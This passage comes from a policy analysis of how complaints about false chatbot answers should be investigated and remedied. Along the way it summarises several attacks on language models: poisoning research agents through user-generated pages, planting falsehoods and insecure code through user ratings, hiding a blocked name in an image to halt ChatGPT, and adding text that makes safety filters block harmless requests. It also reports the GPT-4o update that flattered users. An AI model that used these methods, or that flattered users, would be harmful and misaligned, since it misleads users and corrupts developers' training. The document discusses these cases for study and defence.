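The true effect therefore probably lies between about 4 and 20 points. With 50 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −5 to 29 points, so the investigator could not tell whether the sentence had misled anyone.

A complainant who reported only the 30 per cent would overstate the effect by a factor of two and a half. A badly chosen control can exaggerate it nearly as much. If the control group read about a kitchen sponge instead, perhaps 3 per cent would mention doctors, and the apparent effect would grow to 27 percentage points.

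The question's wording also matters. "Does the answer mean that doctors treat patients with this cream?" invites people to say yes. If that raises the share of yes answers by ten points in both groups, comparing them with each other cancels the effect. But a question about what "the sentence about hospitals" implies can prompt only the group that saw the sentence, and the control group can't correct for that bias.

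The choice of respondents can also inflate the result. Suppose the complainant recruits respondents from a mailing list that has already received a message about the misleading hospital claim. These respondents know which answer helps the campaign, and those in the test group will recognise the sentence. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because the message affects the two groups differently.

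Developers can shrink the result just as easily. They could survey pharmacists, who know how hospitals use such creams, or leave the phrase "trusted by hospitals" in the control version, so that it misleads both groups. The independent investigator who chooses the respondents should therefore choose the control too, and publish the questions with the results.

Even after a sound survey, the investigator still has to decide whether 12 points is enough to count as the FTC's "significant minority".

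### Planting a falsehood and then complaining

Someone could post a false claim online, wait for an AI system to repeat it, and then complain about the system. The complaint would show a complete conversation with a neutral question, and rerunning the prompt would not expose the trick because the system might repeat the false claim.

Planting false content in research agents' reports is feasible, at least in simulation. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three openly available research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write reports with citations. For related questions, the agents often found the same pages, including Reddit discussions that anyone can add to. The researchers made up products and services, then added a short recommendation to the search extract from one such page for each topic. Depending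 on the agent, between 22 and 37 per cent of all reports mentioned the invented item.

A separate test used 460 questions about medical supplements and a compound that does not exist. The agent's report mentioned the compound in 10 per cent of cases.

The researchers altered the search results before the agents received them, so they never posted anything false on the live web. They did not attack commercial systems. About 12 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's citations were to user-generated pages, compared with 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's equivalent, so exposure probably varies greatly between products. The attacks also promoted things, and an agent might treat an accusation against a named person more cautiously than a restaurant tip.

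Moderators of some online communities have reported attempts to influence AI answers in this way, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe anyone who planted a falsehood and then complained when a system repeated it. An investigator should look for evidence that someone did both, without presuming it.

The most useful evidence is a saved copy of the pages the system consulted, since someone who planted false text there could delete it before complaining. The investigator can remove a suspicious page from the search results and rerun the question. If the false answer disappears, that page probably caused it. Edit histories and posting dates may then show who wrote the text.

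Often they won't, and a genuine victim's case can look the same as a staged one. A rival could have planted the claim about the magnesium tablets, and the maker could have discovered it through a chatbot. If the maker planted the claim itself, that is a reason to refuse it compensation, but the false answer still needs correcting because other users are receiving it.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

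The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns copying, not deception, but it has produced a long argument about evidence obtained by provoking a model. An exhibit to the newspaper's December 2023 complaint showed ChatGPT reproducing Times articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products. In the filing quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), OpenAI said that the results took tens of thousands of attempts and exploited a bug.

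The Times answered that the opening words or sentences of its articles had been enough as prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reported. Two years later, OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

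The two accounts are compatible, since a short opening might produce an article only after many tries. An output that took 10,000 attempts can still show that a model is able to reproduce an article, which matters if the question is whether the model has stored a copy, but it shows very little about how often ordinary users receive one.

OpenAI addressed that question in September 2026 in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*. The company told the court that its expert had searched 20 million ordinary conversations and found 24 word-for-word copies from the publishers' works, a rate of 0.00012 per cent. OpenAI also said that the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates.

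Even rare copying can produce many copies at OpenAI's scale. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, more than a billion people use its models each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, that rate would produce about 1,200 copies a week.

Even with the same number of copies, the rate of copying also depends heavily on which conversations are counted. OpenAI (2025) had earlier told the court that more than 99.99 per cent of the 20 million conversations did not relate to the publishers' claims about copied outputs, and that the publishers conceded this. That would leave fewer than 2,000, and 24 copies among 2,000 conversations is 1.2 per cent. The two figures may use different definitions of what counts as related, so 1.2 per cent is not a reliable estimate.

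OpenAI's expert also ran prompts about 710 randomly chosen works and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. But the expert would probably have found none even at the rate of copying found in the logs, because 68,000 outputs would then contain an average of only 0.08 copies.

Both sides also tried to make the models reproduce text from the works. OpenAI's expert entered more than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works and recovered an average of 2.3 per cent of their text. Experts for some of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings that ChatGPT's users cannot access. OpenAI says these experts extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of those publishers' works. Such tests can reveal what a model has stored, but an investigator who wants to know what customers see should test the product they use.

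The parties have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial on whether the training was fair use and on related claims. Stein approved 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6 and had not yet ruled, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

### X Corp. and Media Matters

One advertising dispute is about how to describe evidence that is real but unusual. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, published screenshots of advertisements for Apple, IBM and other brands beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several companies stopped advertising on the site, and X sued Media Matters.

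X's complaint (2023) alleges that Media Matters used an account that followed only 30 others, all either extremists or large advertisers, while a typical active user follows 219. X says Media Matters then scrolled and refreshed until the account had seen 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as an ordinary user. According to X, the published images left out the surrounding posts, and for three of the brands, no other user had seen the same pairing of advertisement and post.

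Media Matters has called the suit frivolous. Engadget's *X lawsuit accuses Media Matters of running a campaign* pointed out that, by X's own account, Media Matters had not exactly manufactured the images, since X really did display those advertisements beside those posts. X's stronger argument is about the overall impression. X says readers took the pairings for a normal experience because Media Matters did not disclose how it had obtained them.

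X calculated that the pairings made up less than a millionth of one per cent of that day's advertising views, dividing fewer than 50 views by all 5.5 billion advertisements shown. It counted only views involving the posts in the article. The figure therefore does not measure how often X placed advertisements beside any pro-Nazi post, which an advertiser might care about more. X also took its numbers from internal data that outsiders could not check when X sued.

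A quick attempt to reproduce the result was inconclusive. Writers at Public, a newsletter, followed eleven of the neo-Nazi accounts and refreshed two feeds more than ten times each without seeing such a pairing. Twenty refreshes without a pairing would still be consistent with pairings appearing on up to 14 per cent of refreshes. The writers also ran the test three days after the article appeared, so X had had time to make changes.

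The parties are still exchanging evidence. In April 2026 a Texas judge ordered Media Matters to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). In July the court ordered X to produce formerly public posts that it had deleted (Mealey's, *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute*, 2026).

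X has also sued abroad, and Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on its defence, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Such costs could discourage honest testers. A complaints process should let people safely report outputs they provoked if they disclose how they did it, because a deliberate test is sometimes the only way to find a serious fault.

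### When the developer holds the logs

Most of these checks depend on records that the developer controls. The developer could dismiss a true complaint by claiming that the user provoked the output, search its logs badly, or delete the conversation that would prove it wrong.

In the Times case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. She found them relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. OpenAI had offered to run the search itself and produce only the conversations involving the publishers. Wang refused, and Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported.

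Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Older logs matter because a rate measured after a fix can understate the earlier problem.

In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond. The accusation is unproven, but a complaints process shouldn't depend on the developer's good faith.

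Opening the logs reduces the privacy of users who have nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI objected to the order for this reason, and says it removed identifying details and tightly controlled access. Testing most complaints requires far fewer than 20 million conversations. An independent examiner could write the search, run it on the developer's computers, and take away only the counts and the matching passages.

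Developers should also have to preserve the relevant logs and model version as soon as a serious complaint arrives. A developer that blames a leading prompt for the output should produce that prompt. If the developer deletes the log after learning of the complaint, the investigator should accept the complainant's account unless other evidence contradicts it. This should not apply if the developer deleted the log routinely before the complaint or at the user's request.

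Investigators can rerun prompts from ordinary accounts that the developer cannot identify, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare special answers. These tests matter most when someone heard a false answer from a voice assistant and has no copy of it. If the developer kept no recording either, reproducing the error a few times would support the complaint, but failing to reproduce it would leave the complaint unproven without disproving it.

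## Choosing a remedy in proportion to the evidence

When an investigator concludes that a chatbot's answer is probably false, the developer still has to decide how much to change. It could reword one sentence or withdraw the whole model, and a broader remedy removes a larger number of accurate answers along with the false one. If developers respond to weak evidence with broad remedies, a dishonest complainant can get a true answer removed without showing that it was wrong.

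The best-documented disputes over remedies all began with outputs that somebody reported as false, such as the murder story about Holmen. So whatever one thinks of the complainant, these disputes raise the question of how broad the response should have been.

### Seven remedies, from narrow to broad

The times in this table are rough, since they depend on the system and on how quickly the developer acts.

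| Remedy | Speed | What else it removes | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a source | Days or weeks | Nothing, if the correction is accurate | Easy |
| Add context | Hours or days | Nothing, though readers may skip it | Easy |
| Fix one answer | Days | Perhaps some closely related answers | Easy, if the developer keeps the old version |
| Block a name or topic | Minutes or hours | Every true answer that mentions it | Easy, if anyone notices the mistake |
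| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Hard to predict, because unrelated answers can change | Difficult once other work builds on the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Everything the model did well | Easy for the developer, less so for users who had to switch |
| Pay or make concessions | Months | Nothing directly, but the complainant may gain influence over other answers | Rarely possible |

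Correcting a source helps only if the chatbot looks the source up. Correcting a false web page about the magnesium tablets would work, for example, if the chatbot had drawn on that page, but not if it produced the falsehood without searching.

Developers have several ways to fix an answer or block a name. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes hidden instructions that the developer adds to every user's prompt, which could include a list of people the model should avoid mentioning. A filter can check prompts or answers for an exact name or for other references to the person. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on example questions and answers, changes the model itself, but usually not enough to remove what it has learned about someone.

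Full retraining is rarely realistic for one complaint. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the energy cost alone at up to several million dollars. Machine unlearning, which aims to remove particular data without full retraining, was still far from ready for use, and the methods under discussion would have required developers to redesign how they build models.

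Money compensates the complainant but leaves the false answer in place for everyone else, so a payment should accompany another remedy.

### How sure to be before acting

Reviewers can compare the expected cost of acting with the expected cost of doing nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the output broke a rule. *H* is the harm of leaving it in place if it did, and *C* is the cost of wrongful suppression if it did not. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × H, while acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Acting is better when:

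p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose the answer about the magnesium tablets would do 9 units of harm if it was false, and correcting it would do users 1 unit of harm if it was true. The reviewer should then correct it once the probability of a violation passes 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent. Withdrawing the chatbot when the answer was true would do 20 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 20 ÷ 29, or about 69 per cent.

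The 400 prepared letters left the probability at 4 per cent or less, too low to justify either the correction or a withdrawal. Three independent complaints raised it to 39 per cent, enough for the correction but not for a withdrawal. Five raised it to 91 per cent, enough for either remedy.

Passing the threshold means only that a remedy is better than doing nothing. At 91 per cent, the correction prevents an expected 8.2 units of harm and risks 0.1, a net gain of 8.1. Withdrawal prevents the same harm but risks 1.8 units, so its net gain is 6.4. If both remedies would stop the falsehood, the reviewer should choose the correction.

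Even that comparison is too kind to withdrawal, because the formula assumes that acting on a justified complaint costs nothing. Users lose a withdrawn chatbot's other answers whether or not the complaint was right. If *K* is the value of what they lose when it was right, the threshold becomes:

p > C ÷ (C + H − K)

If K is 15, the threshold for withdrawing the chatbot is 20 ÷ 14, or 143 per cent. No amount of evidence could justify withdrawal, because it would do 15 units of harm to prevent 9. But if the chatbot were giving out dangerous drug doses and H were 100, the threshold would be 20 ÷ 105, or 19 per cent. A reviewer shouldn't wait for near certainty then, unless a narrower measure would stop the danger just as quickly.

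This method is open to manipulation because somebody has to choose the numbers. An organiser who persuades the reviewer to double H from 9 to 18 lowers the threshold for the correction from 10 to 5 per cent, without offering any evidence that the answer is false. Developers have the opposite incentive and will tend to exaggerate C. Reviewers can limit both problems by setting rough values for each type of harm and remedy before they know who is complaining.

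### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to print the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A simple filter stopped the answer before it reached the user. The names caused no trouble for developers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface.

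The practice probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. The company agreed within that deadline, in April 2023, to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article.

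OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later added that a tool had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). OpenAI had unblocked that name by December 3 but did not explain the other blocks. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) found that four of the names still stopped the chatbot. Turley's was still blocked in April 2025, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group.

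Complaints about false answers explain only part of the list. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, said he had never asked for his name to be blocked and did not know why it was. Ars Technica also found that ChatGPT still discussed Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI.

The block removed everything true about the people who did complain, along with the false accusation. A student could no longer ask ChatGPT about Turley's legal writing. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) asked whether people should have a "positive right to be known", and noted that American law had no established precedent for one. The cartoonist Rall says in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* that ChatGPT stopped discussing him after he wrote a newspaper article accusing it of libel. He regards this as punishment, but OpenAI did not answer his questions, and a cautious legal department could also explain it.

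Blocking a name also affects unrelated people. Many people are called David Mayer, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list while the name was blocked.

### How others can exploit a block

Anyone who knows a blocked name can use it to stop ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering inside a picture of a maths problem. ChatGPT read the name and stopped, and a user who could not make out the lettering would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to it.

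This gives dishonest complainants another reason to seek a block. The maker of the magnesium tablets might complain until a developer blocks the name of a chemist who criticised the tablets. The chatbot could then no longer tell users about the chemist's research. Anyone could also stop it from summarising an unrelated page by adding the chemist's name to that page. Safety filters that learn from user reports have a similar weakness.

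A more careful filter would block only the false claim. It would stop an answer that says Hood was convicted of bribery but allow one that describes him as a whistleblower. It would take longer to build and will miss some rewordings, so there is still a case for blocking the name for a few days while the developer builds it.

### Temporary, logged and expiring measures

A temporary block is most useful when the harm is happening now. Suppose that permanently blocking a company's name would do 5 units of harm if the complaint was wrong and prevent 9 units if it was right. The threshold is then 36 per cent. A two-week block might do only 0.2 units of harm, yet prevent 3 units because many customers are about to renew their contracts. The threshold falls to 0.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 6 per cent. If the harm were spread evenly over time, a shorter block would reduce the harm done and the harm prevented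 in the same proportion, so the threshold would stay the same and the main benefit would be that a mistake does not last.

The block needs a fixed end date. In its complaint for Holmen, noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation. The request was reasonable, but noyb filed the complaint in March 2025 and still lists the case as pending 20 months later. A restriction that lasts as long as an investigation can easily become permanent in practice.

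For each block, the developer should record the complaint behind it, the evidence, who approved it and when it ends. With such a log, OpenAI could have quickly found out why its tool had flagged "David Mayer". The developer should also tell the person whose name it blocks; Turley says OpenAI never contacted him. Users should see a message saying that a restriction applies, instead of an unexplained error.

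An expiry date could hurt genuine victims if they had to prove their case again every fortnight. The developer should therefore rerun the test questions before a block ends and extend it if the falsehood returns. Publishing the full log would spread false accusations further, for example by listing people whom a chatbot had wrongly called rapists. The developer could instead publish the number and length of its blocks and show the names only to an independent reviewer.

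### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is a Google model that developers can use in their own software. Until late October 2025 it was also available on AI Studio, a Google website for trying out models. When someone asked it whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape, its answer described a made-up accusation and included links to news articles that did not exist.

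Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive on a Friday, and within hours the company announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. The announcement did not mention her. In it, Google said the removal was to "prevent this confusion", as quoted in Analytics Insight's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Marsha Blackburn Defamation Storm*, and that developers could still use the model through its API. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that Google said it had not meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions.

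According to *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Google replied that such "hallucinations" are unavoidable in all large language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio had sufficiently reduced the risk. Blackburn rejected both claims. She also saw a pattern of bias against conservatives, because Google's tools had made similar accusations against Starbuck.

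Google's response was in one way broader than the complaint required, because people who used Gemma on AI Studio to write code or edit text also lost access to it. But correcting only the answer about Blackburn would have been too narrow. A model that invents news articles about one senator may well do the same to other people, and an ordinary person could not expect Google to act within hours. If the website was leading consumers to treat a developers' tool as a reference work, removing the model from it was a fairly measured response. Google could have justified the removal better by publishing how often Gemma invented accusations when asked about a random sample of names.

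Blackburn's position as a senator may also help explain the speed, because companies have reasons to please senators that are unrelated to the evidence.

### Starbuck's settlement with Meta and his suit against Google

Starbuck discovered Meta AI's claims about the Capitol riot in August 2024 and sued in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The parties settled in August 2025. His advisory role at Meta covers both political bias and invented information, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. In a joint statement, he and Meta said the company had made "tremendous strides" on both since they began talking. Starbuck would not say whether Meta had also paid him, according to *Meta makes conservative activist an AI bias advisor following lawsuit*.

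Work on invented information follows from his complaint. The role on political bias goes further, because a false claim about where one man was on January 6 is little evidence of how a model handles political questions in general. Meta may have wanted his advice anyway. But when a company grants such a role in a settlement, outsiders can't tell which answers changed because of it, and others may conclude that suing is a good way to gain influence over a model. Meta could have reduced this risk by consulting people with several political views and publishing what they recommended.

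Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 for $15 million in damages, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. Google told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled. Starbuck's lawyer called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming", Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*.

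The Delaware Superior Court's opinion sets out Starbuck's allegations, which are still unproven, about how he tried to get the problem fixed. He says he told Google in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. An employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He sent written notices to Google in July and August 2025, and he alleges that all 22 outputs in the lawsuit date from after those notices.

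Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have remedied the problem. The judge knew of no binding authority that required this so early in a case. A complaints process should not require it of complainants either, because the developer knows far more about which remedies would work. The developer should have to list the options for the reviewer and estimate what each would remove.

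### When a developer counts only its own risk

A developer bears little of the harm from removing a true answer. Suppose that correcting the answer about the magnesium tablets, if it was true, would harm users by 1 unit but the developer by only 0.1. If the developer uses its own figure and expects to bear all 9 units of harm from a false answer through lawsuits and bad publicity, its threshold falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 ÷ 9.1, or about 1.1 per cent. A single complaint that raises the probability of a false answer to 4 per cent would then be enough for the developer to remove the answer.

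Legal fees can also remove the threshold altogether, because defending a lawsuit costs money even if the answer is true. If the developer expects to spend 2 units on lawyers whatever the facts, and removing the answer costs it 0.1, it saves money by giving in even when it is sure that the complaint is false. The attacker then needs a credible threat but no evidence. The subtitle of Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes OpenAI's filter as a way to avoid "nuisance threats", although OpenAI has not confirmed that motive.

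The same self-interest leads developers to neglect people who pose little threat to them. Hood set a deadline backed by the prospect of a lawsuit, and OpenAI agreed to a filter within weeks. Holmen wrote to the company about a worse accusation and got what noyb calls a "template-answer". Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they show why a developer's response is a poor guide to the strength of a complaint.

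American defamation law adds to the pressure, because a refusal to retract can help a public figure prove that the developer was at least reckless, as the Delaware Superior Court noted. The risk of ignoring a warning helps people with genuine complaints, but it also helps people who want a true answer removed, since a warning letter is easy to send. A developer can protect itself without giving in to every complaint by checking each one promptly and recording its reasons for keeping an answer.

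Reviewers should base C on what users would lose, and they should be able to reject a remedy as too broad even if the developer and the complainant have agreed to it. Both may be willing to suppress a true answer, and nobody in the negotiation represents the users who would have read it.

### Do narrow fixes leave the cause in place?

The main objection to narrow fixes is that they leave the model unchanged, so it may repeat the same falsehood or produce a new one. In Holmen's case, OpenAI told the BBC that his complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb agrees that ChatGPT has stopped calling him a murderer. But it argues that the false information may still be inside the system, that data protection law covers it there too, and that only retraining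 the whole model could give him certainty.

Starbuck's account supports the objection more strongly. If it is accurate, Google's tools produced one set of falsehoods about him in 2023 and a different set in 2025, after Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini product. Correcting the earlier answers one by one would not have prevented the later ones.

Retraining is difficult, however, because someone first has to find what to remove. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes an access request that a person in the Netherlands made to OpenAI. The company replied that its training data has no index of people. It could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, and did not find this person's, but such a search would miss other mentions. OpenAI offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The complaint began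 in October 2023, and the commission closed it in May 2025.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, points out that existing unlearning methods assume somebody already knows which facts the model has stored. Staufer's test compares the probability a model assigns to the true fact about a person with the probability it assigns to plausible alternatives, over several wordings of the question. Across 200 people and 15 models, larger models had memorised more, and models had memorised more about people with a bigger presence on the web.

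Holmen was not a public figure, and the murders never happened, so the model probably made up the story instead of repeating something it had stored. It correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, which may have come from its training data. Deleting those details would not stop it from inventing a crime for him. The underlying fault is that the model answers confidently about people it has little information about, and a developer has to fix that for everyone.

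The developer can therefore correct the individual answer at once and leave any general fault to the next planned round of training. To test for such a fault, it could ask the model neutral questions about, say, 1,000 private individuals who have agreed to take part. If the model invents crimes for five of them, the developer has good evidence for retraining, and no single complainant has influenced what the model learns. The test also protects people who would never have discovered that a chatbot was accusing them.

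The developer should repeat the complainant's questions whenever it releases a new model, because a filter or instruction written for the old model may not work on the new one. If the falsehood returns, the developer should restore the fix without waiting for another complaint, and the reviewer should consider a broader remedy.

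## Keeping false reports out of training and safety filters

A false complaint can change what a chatbot tells people even if no reviewer upholds it. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and they retrain safety filters on examples of misuse that the filters missed. Someone who gets enough false ratings or examples into either kind of training could alter future answers.

### How a rating reaches a model

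Feedback can enter training when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, this can send the entire conversation to training even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on it, but removes the link to the user's ID before using it. A written report can also enter training if the developer turns it into an example of a bad answer.

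The developer then selects which examples to use and trains the model to favour the kinds of answers that people rated highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same question. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. KTO adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for each rated answer is:

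loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

- f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote.
- r is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.
- z measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one overall.
- β sets how sharply the loss responds to a change in probability.
- σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

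The loss formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Before training, r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. If β is 1 and z stays at 0, doubling the probability of an upvoted answer cuts the loss to 0.33, and so does halving the probability of a downvoted one.

OpenAI combines ratings with other signals, such as whether answers are correct and safe, and gives each signal a weight. Before release, it runs automated tests, asks experts to try the model, and gives it to a small number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this process failed in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Automated tests had looked good and trial users had liked the new version, so OpenAI released it even though some expert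 testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing it within days.

Nobody has suggested that a campaign caused this. Sincere ratings from users who liked being agreed with may have been enough, though the update also changed other things, including the chatbot's memory, and OpenAI believes the changes caused the problem in combination. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. But leaving ratings out would also lose useful information, because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

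### Honest feedback is noisy too

People rate answers by writing "great job" or "that's wrong" in their next message, as well as by clicking buttons. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such remarks in two large collections of real conversations. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of them, they found users praising chatbots for going along with improper requests. A developer that rewarded every praised answer would teach its model to go along with such requests.

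Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Mistral and Vicuna, to give more answers like the praised ones and fewer like the criticised ones. Mistral's score on a test of short questions rose from 3.09 to 5.08 after training on one collection. Vicuna's score, after training on the other collection, stayed at 6.09 on that test and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder one. Identifying the feedback was also unreliable, as a model that had to sort every follow-up message in a conversation into praise, criticism or neither agreed with human readers only 55 per cent of the time.

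*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that raters also disagree because some answers are hard to judge and few experts are available. A developer therefore can't treat odd or contradictory ratings as signs of an attack. Discarding them all would remove many honest ratings, including some from experts who disagree with a popular mistake.

### The MIT feedback study

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant false claims in a model through ratings. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, but could not write the answers or access the training system. It therefore had to get the model to produce the falsehood some of the time and upvote those answers.

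The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 training examples. Ten per cent of the examples were poisoned, meaning they came from the attacker, and the rest were ordinary feedback from a public dataset.

The researchers first measured an upper bound by giving the attacker privileged access to put false answers directly into the training data. The trained model chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials and gave it in answer to 93 per cent of open questions. These figures do not measure what a user could do with a thumbs-up button.

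When attackers had only user access, the results depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. In multiple-choice tests, the model accepted false claims about invented things, such as an animal that doesn't exist, 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 to 65 per cent of the time after it. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 per cent. Each question offered only two options, so guessing would produce the falsehood half the time. At 51 per cent, the attack had removed the model's ability to identify the animal as invented, but had not taught it that the animal exists.

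The false facts mostly failed to appear when the model was asked open questions, which are closer to what users ask. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples, the model repeated the falsehood in only 16 per cent of its answers. Insecure code was the exception. After the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60 per cent of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned.

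Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. In the fake-news test, 100 poisoned examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a success rate of 73 per cent, so developers can't assume that having many honest users will protect them. This result also came from multiple-choice questions.

The effects were much weaker under DPO than under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. The DPO rates were about 11 per cent in multiple-choice tests and 5 per cent on open questions. A later experiment with DPO found a similar gap between preferring an answer and giving it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10 per cent of the training pairs rewarded unsolicited hostile opinions about AI. The models learned to prefer the hostile answer in nearly all of those pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

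The MIT study shows that ratings can change more than a model's tone. It doesn't show that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot. Developers of commercial chatbots may select and check their data in ways the researchers could not test.

The study also tested only the promotion of false claims, so the idea that this attack could suppress true answers is an inference from the method. An attacker might repeatedly downvote a true answer, which could plausibly work because KTO treats upvotes and downvotes symmetrically. Suppression would be easier in one respect, because the chatbot already gives the true answer without prompting. But making one answer less likely doesn't determine what replaces it, and the replacement might be the same fact in other words.

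### What a false alarm does

A safety filter is usually a separate model that reads the user's request, the chatbot's answer or both, and decides whether to let them through. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for example, real-time safeguards may block or limit certain outputs.

When a filter wrongly blocks a harmless request, the user never receives the answer, even if the chatbot could have answered correctly. A filter that wrongly flags one subject has much the same effect as blocking a name, but it is harder to notice because the model has not changed and nobody has added the subject to a list.

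Filters can develop this fault without any attack. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces some needless refusals to harmless cues that a model learned to associate with danger during safety training. If most of the dangerous examples in a filter's training data happened to mention dietary supplements, the filter might block ordinary questions about magnesium tablets.

### Provoking false alarms from outside

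Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. In a study first released in 2024, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, added short pieces of text to harmless requests to make filters reject them. The results depended on how much access the attacker had:

| Access | Target | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the filter's parameters | Llama Guard 3 | Over 97% with the text in its best position |
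| Queries only | Llama Guard 3 | 51–87% |
| Queries only | GPT-3.5 | 16–53% |
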